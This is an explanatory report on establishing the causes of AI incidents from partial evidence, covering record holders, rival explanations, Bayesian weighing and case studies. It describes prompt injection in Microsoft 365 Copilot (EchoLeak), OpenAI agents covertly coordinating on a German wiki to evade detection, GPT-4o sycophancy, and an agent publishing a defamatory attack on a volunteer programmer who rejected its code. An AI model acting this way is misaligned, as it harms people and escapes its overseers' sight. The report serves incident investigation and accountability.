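# Establishing the Cause of a Reported AI Incident from Partial Evidence

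## Who holds the records when an AI incident is reported

An AI incident report is a claim, by anyone, that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm on a particular occasion. A customer may report that a chatbot disclosed a stranger's address, or a website owner may report that an automated account wiped a page. Establishing the cause means finding out what led to the reported harm. The system may have gone wrong by itself, an outsider may have tampered with it, or the person running it may have told it to do what it did. It may also be that a person caused the harm and blamed the AI, or that the reported event never happened.

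AI systems have no standard equivalent of the flight recorder that investigators can usually start from after a plane crash. The evidence is split among several companies and people, most of whom have a stake in the findings. The public usually sees only a news story or a database entry.

### The parts of an agent

Many reports that are hard to resolve concern agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can act over many steps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how an agent has several parts and an incident can begin in any of them.

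An AI agent is built around a model, a trained program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a web page or send an email by itself, so it runs within ordinary software that developers call scaffolding. The scaffolding assembles the text the model receives, reads the reply and carries out any action specified in it. The assembled text includes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions about the agent's role and limits. Tools are whatever the scaffolding can operate for the model, such as a browser or a payment service, and accounts and passwords let those tools act on other people's systems. Many agents also have a memory, which consists of notes that the scaffolding saves from earlier sessions and later includes in the text it gives the model.

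A fault in any of these parts can look like a fault in the model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt. People reading the replies could see that something was wrong with Grok, but they could not tell from the replies alone which part was at fault.

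The provider is the company that runs or supplies the model. The operator is the person or organisation that configures an agent and sets it to work. One company can be both.

### One edit, from instruction to effect

Suppose a small hotel runs an AI agent whose only instruction is to update the hotel's entry on the town's public wiki. The next morning, the owner of a guesthouse across the street finds the guesthouse's entry missing from the same page and complains that an AI deleted it.

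The instruction first reaches the scaffolding, which may run on the hotel's own computer or on a server it rents. If the hotel has left logging on, the scaffolding writes the instruction to a log. A log is a list that a program adds to as it runs, with one entry per event. Each entry normally gives a time, the name of an account or component, and a short description of what happened. The log contains only what a programmer chose to record, and it is usually a file that anyone with administrator rights can edit or delete. At this point the hotel holds the instruction, the agent's settings, its saved memory and any system prompt the hotel wrote.

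The scaffolding then joins all this into one text and sends it to the provider, which runs the model on its machines. The provider can record everything the model received and produced, along with the model version and the customer's account. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A guesthouse owner who notices the deletion after six weeks may find that the best record no longer exists. If the hotel had run a downloaded model on its own hardware, no provider would have had a log.

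The model replies with a request to open the wiki page, often after writing a reasoning trace, the text in which it plans its steps. The provider may have the whole trace, while the hotel sees only the final answer. Ezell and colleagues count these traces among the most useful evidence but caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

Next the scaffolding opens the page in a browser and passes its contents back to the model. An outsider may have planted text on the page that the model treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. To check for this, an investigator needs the page exactly as the model received it, because a copy from the following day may no longer contain the planted text.

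Who has the browser's records depends on where the browser runs. OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, used OpenAI's browser rather than the user's. If the browser runs on the hotel's computer, the hotel keeps the history and cookies. Even a full set of browser snapshots can leave gaps. Ezell and colleagues point out that snapshots from one session may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data collection policy in an earlier session.

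The agent now logs in and saves its edit. It may use the hotel's account, one its developer supplied, or one it opened itself. The wiki's server receives an ordinary web request and adds a line to its log with the time, network address, account and page. That line may not show whether a program or a person sent the request, or what instruction led to it. A hotel employee who deleted the rival's entry by hand from the same office and account could leave the same line. The guesthouse owner has a screenshot, perhaps a drop in bookings, and whatever the hotel wrote in reply to the complaint.

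| Record | Usual holder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, system prompt, settings, memory | Operator | Whether the model received them in that form |
| Model inputs and outputs, reasoning trace, model version | Provider; the operator often has part | What happened after the output left the provider |
| Tool requests and their results | Operator, or the provider if it runs the tool | Why the model made the request |
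| Server log and edit history | Platform acted on | Whether a person or a program acted, and on whose instruction |
| Screenshots, correspondence, proof of loss | Person harmed | Nearly everything before the effect |

The guesthouse owner cannot tell from the wiki's log alone whether a mistaken agent, a hijacked agent or a spiteful competitor deleted the entry. An investigator with both the hotel's and the provider's logs could establish whether the model received an instruction to delete the entry and where that instruction came from. The investigator would still have to match those logs against the wiki's to confirm that the agent's edit removed the guesthouse. A more complex agent takes more work to investigate because it may contain a second model that checks the first, and filters before and after both, each with its own inputs and outputs.

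EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers reported in 2025 in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real case of the same difficulty. An email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email and had let the data out. They could not tell whether the model had misclassified the hidden text as a request from its user, or had identified it as coming from elsewhere and followed it anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning traces. They would also have needed Microsoft's record of changes to its defences to judge the repair.

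### What the holders stand to gain or lose

A provider whose model went wrong by itself may face lawsuits and lose customers, so it has reason to prefer an explanation in which the operator gave a bad instruction or an attacker broke in. The operator has reason to blame the model instead. A hotel that told its agent to delete a competitor, for example, would much rather call the result a malfunction. The wiki's administrators may not want to advertise how easily a stranger could empty their pages, and the person harmed may want compensation or attention. These interests do not prove that anyone is lying, but whoever hands over a record has usually considered how disclosing it will affect them.

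Developers can study incidents in their own systems far better than outsiders can, but Ezell and colleagues observe that they have poor incentives to share some of what they find. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents spent roughly two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board. OpenAI was both provider and operator, so it held nearly every record apart from the wiki's edit history. According to a Reuters report relayed by CTech, OpenAI officials learned of the incident weeks before it became public and did not disclose it at the time. Two members of the US Congress had already written to OpenAI after an incident at the AI platform Hugging Face to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them, Pat Ryan, said OpenAI had refused to answer. OpenAI says the industry lacks clear standards for disclosing such episodes.

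Two mathematical tools help an outsider check whether a log obtained from an interested party is still the original.

A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a very different one. If the formula is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. Suppose the provider gives the guesthouse owner's lawyer the hash of a log in January and the log itself in March. The lawyer can recompute the hash to check whether anyone altered the file in between. This check cannot reveal whether the provider edited the log before hashing it, or whether the log failed to record the crucial event.

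A digital signature links a file to a signer through two matching numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the file, or in practice from its hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the private key produced the signature and that the file has not changed since. A valid signature does not prove who signed the file, because a thief who copies the private key can also make one, or that the contents are true, because the rightful holder can sign a false statement.

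### Why a database listing does not establish the cause

Hashes and signatures help only someone who has obtained a record, and most compilers of public incident databases have not. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions, and the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, both draw on news articles. Ezell and colleagues found that both lack the key items: activity logs, system details and information about tools.

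The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and the rest. The monitor keeps between 10 and 30 a day (the methodology gives both figures). Another model then writes each entry's title, summary and other details from three articles. The OECD warns that it does not independently verify the news material. Its definition of an incident is also broad, covering any event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to certain harms. This can include both an agent's own mistake and its obedience to a malicious operator, so even an accurate entry may not establish the cause.

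The entries on the DseWiki incident have flaws, including conflicting dates. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates the incident to spring 2024 and gives a count of over 15,000 edits. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* gives the same count but dates the start of the events to May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives no date, reports more than 18,000 messages, and combines the incident with the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page gives the date as 24 May 2026 and describes the connection to OpenAI more cautiously, calling the agents "apparently linked to OpenAI".

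Both wrong dates have the right season but the wrong year. One guess is that the news articles mentioned May or spring without a year and the model supplied one. The duplication is easier to explain, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. The third entry mentions an EU investigation and an admission by OpenAI, so its articles probably came later than the others.

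Errors like these can mislead an investigation. If someone relied on the second entry and asked OpenAI for its logs from May 2023, OpenAI could truthfully reply that they contain nothing of the kind. A reader who found all three might mistake them for three incidents, or for three independent confirmations of one.

Human editors can be more careful and still list cases whose cause nobody has established. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text, reported that only five of 45 citations in a KPMG report accurately matched their sources. The AI Incident Database lists the case under *AI research tool developers*, with a note that the system and extent of AI involvement "remain unconfirmed". In another entry, a judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each over a defective brief, citing either improper use of AI or gross carelessness. Further processing cannot add information that the reports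 lack. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with expert reviewers at classifying the database's reports. Close agreement would mean that the models read the reports as experts do, but the reports could still be wrong.

*The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), a newswire.nz article carried by Newsroom America, describes an entry that failed its database's test for inclusion. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and could not explain how they got there, but stated that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" the section. The court struck the citations, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel and made no finding about where the citations came from.

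By 7 December, the firm Axis Intelligence had listed the case among 48 incidents in its LLM Production Incident Tracker, with generative AI as the system involved. Axis's published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. Axis screens documents using a text-matching rule and a model that must produce an exact quotation from the document, and editors can also add cases. newswire.nz, which spotted the discrepancy, could not determine which route this case had taken. The entry even reported the lawyer's denial accurately. The quotation requirement confirms that the quoted words appear in the judgment, but those words may be a denial.

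Courts often don't need to decide whether AI was used. In March 2026, in the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Prososki v. Regan*, a lawyer denied using AI and blamed a brief full of invented cases and quotations on a cracked laptop screen and the filing of a wrong draft. The judges did not believe the story about the draft, but they left the question of AI undecided because a lawyer must check citations wherever they come from. Nebraska Public Media (2026) called the filings "AI-authored" in its headline, although the court had called them only "potentially AI-generated". The headline may well have been right. In April, while arguing against a suspension, the lawyer admitted for the first time to using AI, according to local television reports that the company Vaquill (2026) relayed on its blog.

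After that, the denial in *State v. Smith* and the listing are each weak evidence by themselves. The brief's version history, the lawyer's accounts with any AI services, and those companies' logs might show where the two citations came from. The court could rule without any of these records, and Axis's screening doesn't require them because it works from the text of documents.

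## The rival explanations and how to tell them apart

An investigator who obtains the records still has to know which explanations to test against them. The obvious ones are:

- Model error: the system, working as deployed and without hostile interference, produced the harmful output or action.
- Compromise: an unauthorised party changed the system, its credentials or its inputs so as to cause the act.
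- Human impersonation: a person performed the act and presented it as an AI system's own.
- Fabrication: the reported event did not happen, or someone invented the evidence for it.

Several explanations could fit the report that the guesthouse's entry vanished from the town wiki. The hotel's agent may have overwritten it while updating the hotel's own entry (model error). A stranger may have planted text on the page that led the agent to delete it (compromise). A hotel employee may have deleted it by hand and blamed the agent (human impersonation). Or the page may never have changed, and the guesthouse owner may have faked a screenshot (fabrication).

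None of these explanations fits a case in which a hotel manager told the agent to delete the entry. The deletion happened, an AI system carried it out, no outsider interfered and the software followed its instructions. The list needs a fifth explanation, directed use, in which a real AI system performed the act because its operator told it to. Without it, an investigator would probably call the deletion a model error, because the literal definition covers any harmful act by a system that nobody tampered with. The provider would then look for a fault in a model that had followed its instructions, and the manager's role would go unnoticed.

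### The questions in order

Five questions, asked in order, separate the explanations:

1. Did the event happen? If someone invented it, the report is a fabrication.
2. Did an AI system perform the act? If a person did and passed it off as the system's, this is human impersonation.
3. Did anyone entitled to instruct the system direct it to perform the act? If so, this is directed use.
4. Did anyone without that right interfere with the system, its credentials or its inputs so as to cause the act? If so, this is compromise.
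5. If not, why did the system act as it did? The explanation is model error, but the investigator still has to find out what went wrong.

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because nobody needs the provider's reasoning traces if the wiki's edit history contains no deletion. It also keeps cases where the agent did as it was told out of the model error category, because the investigator first asks whether someone directed it. Only the operator and people the operator has allowed to use the agent are "entitled" to direct it, which excludes an attacker who takes it over and gives it instructions.

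If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the report may still be an honest mistake. The guesthouse owner may have looked at the wrong page, or another resident may have removed the entry by hand without mentioning AI. Investigators can also find that they are able to answer only some of the questions. Listing *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska case with the fictitious citations, as an AI incident meant assuming the answer to the second question.

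The questions apply to one act at a time, because a single account can post both model-written and human-written text, as happened in a 2024 hoax.

### The Russian bot that ran out of credit

On 18 June 2024 an account on X called hisvault.eth posted what looked like a computer error message. It included the label "RU", a notice that the account's ChatGPT credits had expired, and an instruction in Russian to argue in support of the Trump administration in English. The Daily Dot's *'FSB forgot to pay its bill'* described the account as apparently run by AI in an operation that people were blaming on Russia. (The FSB is Russia's security service.) If the message had been real, it would have been evidence of directed use, in which a Russian operator told a model to post propaganda.

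Doubts appeared the same day. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves a community note, a correction that X users write and rate. According to the note, the message could not have come from OpenAI's API, the interface that outside programs use to access its models, because real API errors have a different format. The note linked to OpenAI's public documentation, so anyone could compare the formats.

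OpenAI reached the same conclusion that October, reporting in *Hoax* (2024) that the message "could not have come from our models". The text imitated JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, but it was not valid JSON and got the model's name wrong.

These mistakes are good evidence that OpenAI's servers did not send the message in that form. They don't by themselves rule out a real bot, because an operator's own badly written software could have composed and posted a faulty error message. OpenAI's customer records are more informative. The company traced earlier posts by the same X account to an OpenAI account and examined that account's requests. Most of them instructed the model to be argumentative, on subjects ranging from fantasy gaming and motorcycles to whether the world is flat. OpenAI found no particular ideology running through the requests, which makes a standing order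 to defend Trump seem unlikely.

Outsiders have only OpenAI's description of those records, and OpenAI had an interest in finding that a Russian troll had not been using its product. But The Daily Dot noted that the same batch of findings included a Russian-origin campaign that did use OpenAI's models, so the company was not suppressing every such case. Together with the format errors, which anyone could check, this makes a strong case for a hoax.

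Other parts of OpenAI's explanation are less certain. The company thinks the activity "likely originated in the United States" and was apparently meant to bait controversy, but it names nobody. It also contradicts itself about how the fake was made. According to the summary at the top of the page, the account used AI to create the message, but the main text describes the message as apparently "manually created". The main text is more detailed and later refers to "likely non-AI activity", so the summary is probably wrong.

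The users who thought a model was writing for the account were partly right. A model wrote the account's earlier argumentative replies, which were cases of directed use. One reply contained an ableist insult, but OpenAI says its models did not generate the insult and some other process added it before posting. The question of whether the account was "a bot" therefore has no single answer, though it may have one for each post.

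Posts about the hoax spread at least a thousand times as far as the original post, which, according to one screenshot, had five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024) reported OpenAI's finding that the hoax was the most widely spread of the efforts OpenAI described. All those posts traced back to the original, so they added no evidence that the message was real.

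The opposite mixture, a real event with one invented piece of evidence, can mislead an investigator just as badly. Suppose the wiki's edit history confirms that the hotel's account deleted the guesthouse's entry, and the guesthouse owner also submits a forged screenshot in which the agent admits to acting out of spite. The deletion still happened, so the investigator should set the screenshot aside and go through the questions again using the remaining evidence. The forgery is a good reason to distrust the owner's other evidence, but not the edit history, provided the owner had no way to change it.

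### Cause and blame in the Binance theft

A but-for cause is anything without which the harm would not have happened. Every incident has many, though people often ask for "the cause". For example, the guesthouse would still have its entry if the hotel had not bought an agent, or if the wiki had not let strangers edit. A contributing cause made the harm more likely, larger or faster, whether or not the harm depended on it. The difference matters when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If the hotel manager ordered the deletion and a stranger's planted text would have caused it anyway, neither is a but-for cause, but both may have contributed.

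An AI tool was one in a long chain of causes behind the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the incident report Binance published on 3 November. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and move its cryptocurrency, downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the team.

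In September someone posing as a project director at a fake company offered another engineer a job. The interviews ended with a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million of the cryptocurrency XRP, then moved on to bitcoin and others.

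On this account, the AI tool was compromised, because people with no right to use it used it against its owner. Greig (2026) reported in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that Binance itself listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. Constantin's summary does not specify whether the attackers altered the tool or only used it from the engineer's computer. Either would count as compromise, but Binance would have to rebuild an altered tool, whereas it would need to narrow the permissions of a tool that accepted an intruder's commands from a trusted computer.

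It is less clear that the theft depended on the tool. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that every step other than the use of the AI tool was conventional, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reuse of credentials, and that "none of it required a model". Segal still considered the use of the victim's own AI to be what was new about the case. The tool was a contributing cause because it helped the attackers reach the two computers. It was a but-for cause only if they had no other way to reach those computers or equally useful ones. They already controlled one engineer's machine, so they may well have had another way.

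Some of the coverage gave AI a larger role. In the full headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, Landymore (2026) attributed the theft to employees' "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from plain-language requests). The article describes an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. No AI system did any harm at that point. The engineer's wish for a coding tool may have been a but-for cause of the June infection, but the same trap could have caught someone looking for any popular program. Landymore also wondered whether the fake recruiter's personal photos and videos were AI-made, but acknowledged that Binance's report left this unclear. If they were, the attackers' use of an image generator would be a case of directed use within the same theft.

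Blame raises separate questions about what people knew, what their duties were and what they could reasonably have prevented. If Binance's account is right, the engineer who took the coding test was a but-for cause of the theft as it unfolded, but was also the victim of a careful deception. Segal pointed out that coding interviews involve running unfamiliar code. Binance may deserve more of the blame for what happened later in the chain. Segal's list includes an overly broad deployment permission, and Greig reported that Binance lost time during the attack working out how to revoke access. The delay probably made the theft larger.

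Richard Teng, Binance's chief executive, said the theft did not result from "one mistake or one breach". This seems true of the sequence Binance described. Emphasising it also suits the company, because a long chain of causes can make each lapse look small.

The evidence is strongest for the loss itself. Cryptocurrency transfers are recorded on public ledgers, so anyone can confirm without relying on Binance that the money moved. Security firms such as Elliptic traced it through about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions. By 3 November, Binance and other platforms had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

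The account of how the attackers moved through the company's computers, including the part the AI tool played, comes mostly from Binance's own investigation. Binance also said that the attackers had removed traces of the initial compromise. Having a security company check the findings was sensible, but Binance chose and paid that company.

US agencies gave the explanation some outside support. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reported that the FBI and the Secret Service held a North Korean hacking group responsible and that the FBI published addresses where the group kept the stolen funds. North Korea denied involvement. The incident would be a compromise whichever foreign group was responsible. But if someone whom Binance had authorised to direct the AI tool had used it to help with the theft, the tool's part would be directed use.

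### Three groups of factors behind an act

A finding of "model error" means that nobody interfered, but it gives an engineer little idea of what to fix. Ezell and colleagues mention two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle, with similar harm. One involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. Classifying both under a category such as "vehicle collision" would lose the information needed to prevent either.

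Ezell and colleagues look for such differences using methods adapted from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices to an individual's slip. They sort the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups.

System factors are features of how the developers built the agent, including the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. They stay the same across users and uses, so one fault can cause a whole class of incidents. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Even with complete access to its own system, OpenAI could say only that several changes, which had looked beneficial individually, "may have played a part" in combination.

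Contextual factors concern the task, tools and information the agent had on the particular occasion. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer support agent that normally looks up order history before giving advice. When a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice. Someone who examined only the model would miss the reason. Planted instructions are also contextual factors, as part of an unsafe information environment.

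Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did with its inputs. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. The hotel's agent might have overlooked the guesthouse's entry, mistaken it for an outdated version of the hotel's, chosen to replace the whole page when a small edit would do, or planned the right edit but saved a page with the end cut off. The wiki's readers would see the same gap in each case, so telling these errors apart takes a detailed activity log. The terms come from research on people, but Ezell and colleagues use them for observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a humanlike mind.

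Unlike the five explanations, the groups do not compete with each other, and most incidents will probably have factors in each. A cognitive error is the cause closest to the harm, and system and contextual factors contribute to that error. Some factors also fit more than one group. For example, an agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting such a factor in whichever group best helps to identify a remedy.

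The framework assumes that an agent took part in the incident. It doesn't cover a person posing as an agent or a made-up event, so an investigator should settle the first two questions before using it. Otherwise the investigator could spend weeks looking for a training flaw to explain a post that a person wrote.

### Cases on the border

Some incidents seem to fit two explanations. People argue most often about prompt injections that a better model would have ignored, because the provider can blame the attacker and the operator can blame the model. Under this report's definitions, such an incident is a compromise because an unauthorised party put text into the system's inputs in order to cause the act, and the act followed. The model's weakness is also a cause, and quite possibly a but-for cause.

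Ezell and colleagues' analysis of EchoLeak, the Microsoft Copilot vulnerability, covers both the attacker's involvement and what the provider could repair. It lists the missing filter under system factors, the malicious email under contextual factors, and the fact that Copilot followed the email's instructions under cognitive errors. Calling the incident a compromise therefore does not excuse the provider.

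The writer's intent helps distinguish an injection from a model error. Suppose the wiki page carried an old note from one human editor asking another to remove the guesthouse's entry, and the hotel's agent obeyed it. The note would have had the same effect as an injection, but this would be a model error because nobody wrote the note to manipulate an AI system. An investigator looking only at the agent's inputs might not be able to tell the difference, and would need to know who wrote the note, when and for whom.

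Operators can also encourage an act without ordering it. Many agents have a persona file, which describes the character the agent should adopt. The dispute over MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer in 2026, is partly about what such a file can explain. For example, the hotel's file might read "never let a competitor get the better of you", and the agent, asked only to update the hotel's entry, might also delete the guesthouse's.

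One reasonable test is whether a new employee with the same file and the same task would have understood that the manager wanted the rival's entry gone. If so, the deletion was directed use. If the file only made aggression more likely, the deletion was a model error and the file was a contributing cause. The investigator could run the agent repeatedly with and without the file. Deletions that occurred only with the file would be good evidence that the agent would not have deleted the entry without it, but not that the manager had asked for a deletion. Even if the manager didn't ask for one, they might deserve most of the blame for giving an agent that character and leaving it unsupervised.

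A person can blame an agent for their own action whether or not the agent took part. A manager who logs in to the agent's account and deletes the entry by hand is impersonating it. If the manager instead tells the agent to delete the entry and later lies that it acted unprompted, the deletion is directed use. Both deletions would look the same in the wiki's log, but the provider's log could distinguish them, because it would contain an instruction and a request to delete the entry only in the second case.

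Sometimes the person and the agent share the work. For example, the manager might write an insulting paragraph about the guesthouse and tell the agent to paste it into the page. Treating the writing and the posting as separate acts avoids an argument about whether the insult "really" came from the AI.

An agent can also pose as a human. Suppose the hotel's agent deletes the entry and signs the edit as a local resident named Anna. An AI system performed the act, but the guesthouse owner will complain about Anna, so there may never be an AI incident report. The false name needs a separate explanation from the deletion. The manager may have told the agent to sign as Anna without asking it to delete anything. If so, the signature is directed use, but the deletion may still be a model error.

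## Weighing incomplete evidence, with the MJ Rathbun case worked through

Investigators rarely have every record they need to settle how an incident happened. They may have a server log but not the provider's log, or an operator's account with nothing to check it against. They can still use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how far each piece of evidence should shift their belief from one explanation towards another.

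### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose an investigator has concluded that the guesthouse's wiki entry is missing either because the hotel manager ordered the deletion (directed use) or because the agent made a mistake (model error). At first the investigator thinks a mistake is four times as likely, so the odds of directed use to model error are 1 to 4.

The investigator then learns that the page listed 20 other businesses, and that the guesthouse was the only one competing with the hotel. A mistake that deleted one entry at random would hit the guesthouse with a probability of 0.05. A manager who wanted to remove an entry would pick the competitor's with a probability of perhaps 0.9.

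The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Here it is 0.9 divided by 0.05, or 18. Bayes' rule in odds form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. A quarter times 18 is 4.5, so direction is now 4.5 times as likely as error, which gives direction a probability of about 82%.

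A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio can change a lot with the details. If the guesthouse's entry stood directly below the hotel's, a clumsy overwrite would hit it far more often than one time in 20. If that probability were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the ratio would fall to 1.8 and the probability of direction to about 31%.

With three or more explanations, the investigator multiplies the starting probability of each by the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then divides each result by the total so that the final probabilities add up to 1.

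These probabilities are easy to read backwards. In the first version of the example, a mistake had a 5% chance of hitting the guesthouse, but the probability that the deletion was a mistake was about 18%. Lawyers call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy. A talk on forensic reporting hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, quotes the forensic scientist Ian Evett's rule for avoiding it: "consider the probability of the evidence, given the proposition."

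### How forensic examiners grade evidence

Evett's rule is the basis of a guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI). According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the network wanted nearly sixty laboratories to interpret and report evidence by the same logic. The Dutch institute had worked that way since 2010. ENFSI (2016) followed this with a primer for lawyers.

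ENFSI's guideline has four requirements: balance, logic, robustness and transparency. For balance, the examiner considers the findings under at least two competing explanations, usually the prosecution's and the defence's. For logic, the examiner gives the probability of the findings under each explanation and leaves the probability of the explanations to the court. The opinion is robust if it can withstand questioning about its data and reasoning, and transparent if someone else can follow how the examiner reached it.

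Many examiners report the ratio in words. In the guideline's sample scale, a ratio between 2 and 10 gives "weak" support, one between 10 and 100 gives "moderate" support, and "extremely strong" support starts at a million. The ratio of 18 in the wiki example would count as moderate, even though it changed the more probable explanation from a mistake to an order. Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, examine the misunderstandings such wording can cause. An obvious misunderstanding is to hear "strong support" as "probably true", because whether something is probably true also depends on the prior odds.

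Someone may also have changed the digital records. Eoghan Casey, a digital evidence specialist at the University of Lausanne, proposed a seven-level scale in 2002 for how far an examiner can rely on such records.

| Level | State of the evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Erroneous |
| C1 | Highly questionable | Highly uncertain |
| C2 | One source, with no protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
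| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but too thin for a firm conclusion or with unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
| C4 | Protected against tampering, or several independent unprotected sources that agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources that agree, with small uncertainties such as lost data | Almost certain |
| C6 | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain |

Casey's levels and likelihood ratios measure different things, so a record can be beyond dispute and still fit two explanations equally well. The wiki's log might reach C4 as evidence that the hotel's account deleted the entry, yet give a likelihood ratio of 1 between an agent that made a mistake and one that followed instructions. In *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, Casey (2025) told students that the field indicates how well the digital evidence fits different causes rather than determining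 the cause of events.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The case suits this kind of analysis because the programmer collected evidence in public, listed it under competing explanations and estimated how likely each explanation was.

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and decide which proposed changes to accept. The library is downloaded about 130 million times a month. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about the case, noted that the proposal answered a request labelled as a good first task for newcomers.

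Shambaugh closed the proposal. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) dates the closing to 11 February and attributes it to matplotlib's ban on bots and agents dealing directly with the project. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had looked up Shambaugh's own contributions and used them to accuse him of hypocrisy, prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post mixed this research with invented details. In a second post the agent drew lessons from the fight, and in a later one it apologised.

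The account ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer. Both the operator and the agent can edit the agent's persona file, called SOUL.md. Nobody has to register an OpenClaw agent, so Shambaugh could not find out who ran this one. In his first post, on 12 February, he judged that probably no human had told the agent to attack.

Press coverage soon added false evidence. The news site Ars Technica published quotations that Shambaugh had never written, then admitted that AI had made them up. It retracted the article, which it said "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh asked for a fuller explanation because readers might doubt the attack itself, and reported that some already did.

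A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The data showed 59 continuous hours of activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The attack appeared eight hours into this period. Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward and prove control of the agent by posting an agreed key from one of its accounts.

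About six days after the attack, someone posted anonymously on the agent's blog as "Rathbun's Operator". The operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog often. Their other messages were mostly a few words long, such as "respond how you want". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was posted, and that after the criticism they only told the agent to act more professionally. They had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single provider saw everything the agent did.

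One sentence of the statement, as Shambaugh quotes it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is literally an admission. It comes between two denials in a text full of slips, so the writer almost certainly left out a "not". An investigator who reads it that way should still disclose the correction, because this is the one sentence that would change the answer.

The operator also published the SOUL.md file. It contains the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't be an asshole," along with instructions to champion free speech and not to stand down when the agent is right. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator as apologizing "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days.

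### What each piece of evidence separates

Shambaugh's fourth post considers three explanations:

- Autonomy (75%): the agent wrote and published the attack with little involvement from the operator.
- Direction (20%): the operator told the agent to write it, or saw it coming and approved.
- Impersonation (5%): there was no agent, and a person wrote the post or produced it in an ordinary chatbot session.

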